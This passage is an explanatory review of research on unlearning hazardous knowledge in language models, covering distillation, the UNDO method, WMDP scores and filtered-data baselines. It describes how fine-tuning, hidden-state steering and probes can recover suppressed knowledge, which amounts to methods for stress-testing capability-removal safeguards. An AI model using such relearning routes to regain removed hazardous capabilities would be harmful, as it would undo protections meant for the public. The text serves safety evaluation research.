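Retraining on filtered data takes a lot of compute and requires sorting all the data first. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a less demanding way to get the same result. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. If the teacher is an unlearned model and the student starts from random weights, the student learns the teacher's behaviour without inheriting its weights. Suppressed knowledge therefore can't pass to the student if it never affects the teacher's output.

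Lee and colleagues first tested the usual ideal of unlearning. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the difference was close to zero, which by any test of behaviour was nearly perfect unlearning. They also trained a student model, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the others, while the student learned at almost the same speed as the English-only model. The pattern was the same when the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

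The result supports using relearning speed as evidence, provided that the comparison is with a model never trained on the unlearned material. Two models with nearly identical outputs differed greatly in what their weights had kept, and comparing each with the English-only model showed this difference.

Lee and colleagues next replaced the ideal teacher with models unlearned by gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes predictions on forgotten text as uniform as possible. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, sometimes almost to the pace of a model trained on filtered data. It helped least with RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right. The uniform-prediction teacher had kept 80% accuracy and got 1.3% of the forbidden problems right. A student that copies a teacher's outputs also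 learns any forbidden knowledge left in them, and full output probabilities reveal more than the teacher's chosen answers.

Training a student from nothing costs about as much as pretraining, so they developed a compromise called UNDO. It partly destroys the unlearned model's weights $\theta$ and repairs the result by distillation:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model is removed. With both constants at 1, the student starts from random weights. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the student more resistant to fine-tuning but required more repair. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute as the retraining. SAM and RepNoise, which are also meant to resist fine-tuning, weakened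 considerably with longer training on the forgotten material.

The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$. With these values, the damage step only multiplies every weight by 0.75, which keeps the weights in the same proportions, so much of the old knowledge could survive. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered MMLU performance by 4.88%, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as pretraining had used. The claim that distillation removes knowledge therefore rests mainly on the small models with random students.

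### A baseline for every test

Models trained on filtered data could supply the never-trained baseline that experiments on WMDP have lacked. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture and amount of training. An experimenter could unlearn hazardous biology from a copy of the unfiltered model, then run the same probe, ablation or fine-tuning test on the filtered, unfiltered and unlearned models. Any gain in the filtered model would come from the test itself, from general biology, or from the few documents the filter missed.

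The scores before any test show that 25% is the wrong baseline for a model ignorant of the hazardous texts. The unfiltered model beats chance by 27.8 points on the full set of questions, and the stronger filter removes only 12.9 of them. The other 14.9 points must come mostly from general biology and hints in the options. If the same proportion held for Zephyr, which scores 64.4%, a version that had never seen the hazardous texts would score about 46%. RMU's 29.9% would be far below that, which suggests that RMU also suppresses ordinary biology. The 62.4% that RMU reached after fine-tuning on five examples would still be much too high for a model without the hazardous knowledge, but NPO's 47.4% would not. This estimate is crude because Zephyr learned from different data and knew more biology before unlearning.

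O'Brien and colleagues also found two cases in which a test or training run seemed to create knowledge. In one, they optimised a change to the hidden states so that the model would answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied it to the rest of the quiz. The change worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the options were visible, but not when the models had to rate each answer separately. They suspect that it taught a general skill at answering multiple-choice questions. On an unlearned model, the same rise in score would have looked like recovered knowledge.

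In the other case, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to contain errors, hoping to make the filtered models more resistant. Their scores often went up. Since they couldn't have learned the right answers from false information, the training probably made them better at exploiting hints in the quiz. Fine-tuning on related text without the answers could raise an unlearned model's score in the same way, and measuring how much would require giving a filtered model the same training.

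O'Brien and colleagues report no linear probes, logit lens or generative probes on their filtered models. They write that little research has examined how deep and shallow ignorance differ inside a model, and they offer their models for studying this. The closest substitutes are Yong and colleagues' image network retrained without aeroplanes and Ye and colleagues' probes on news from after a model's training ended. Neither shows what a probe would find about hazardous biology in a language model that had never studied it. A probe score well above 25% on a filtered model would not be surprising, because such a model already answers many WMDP questions correctly without any help.
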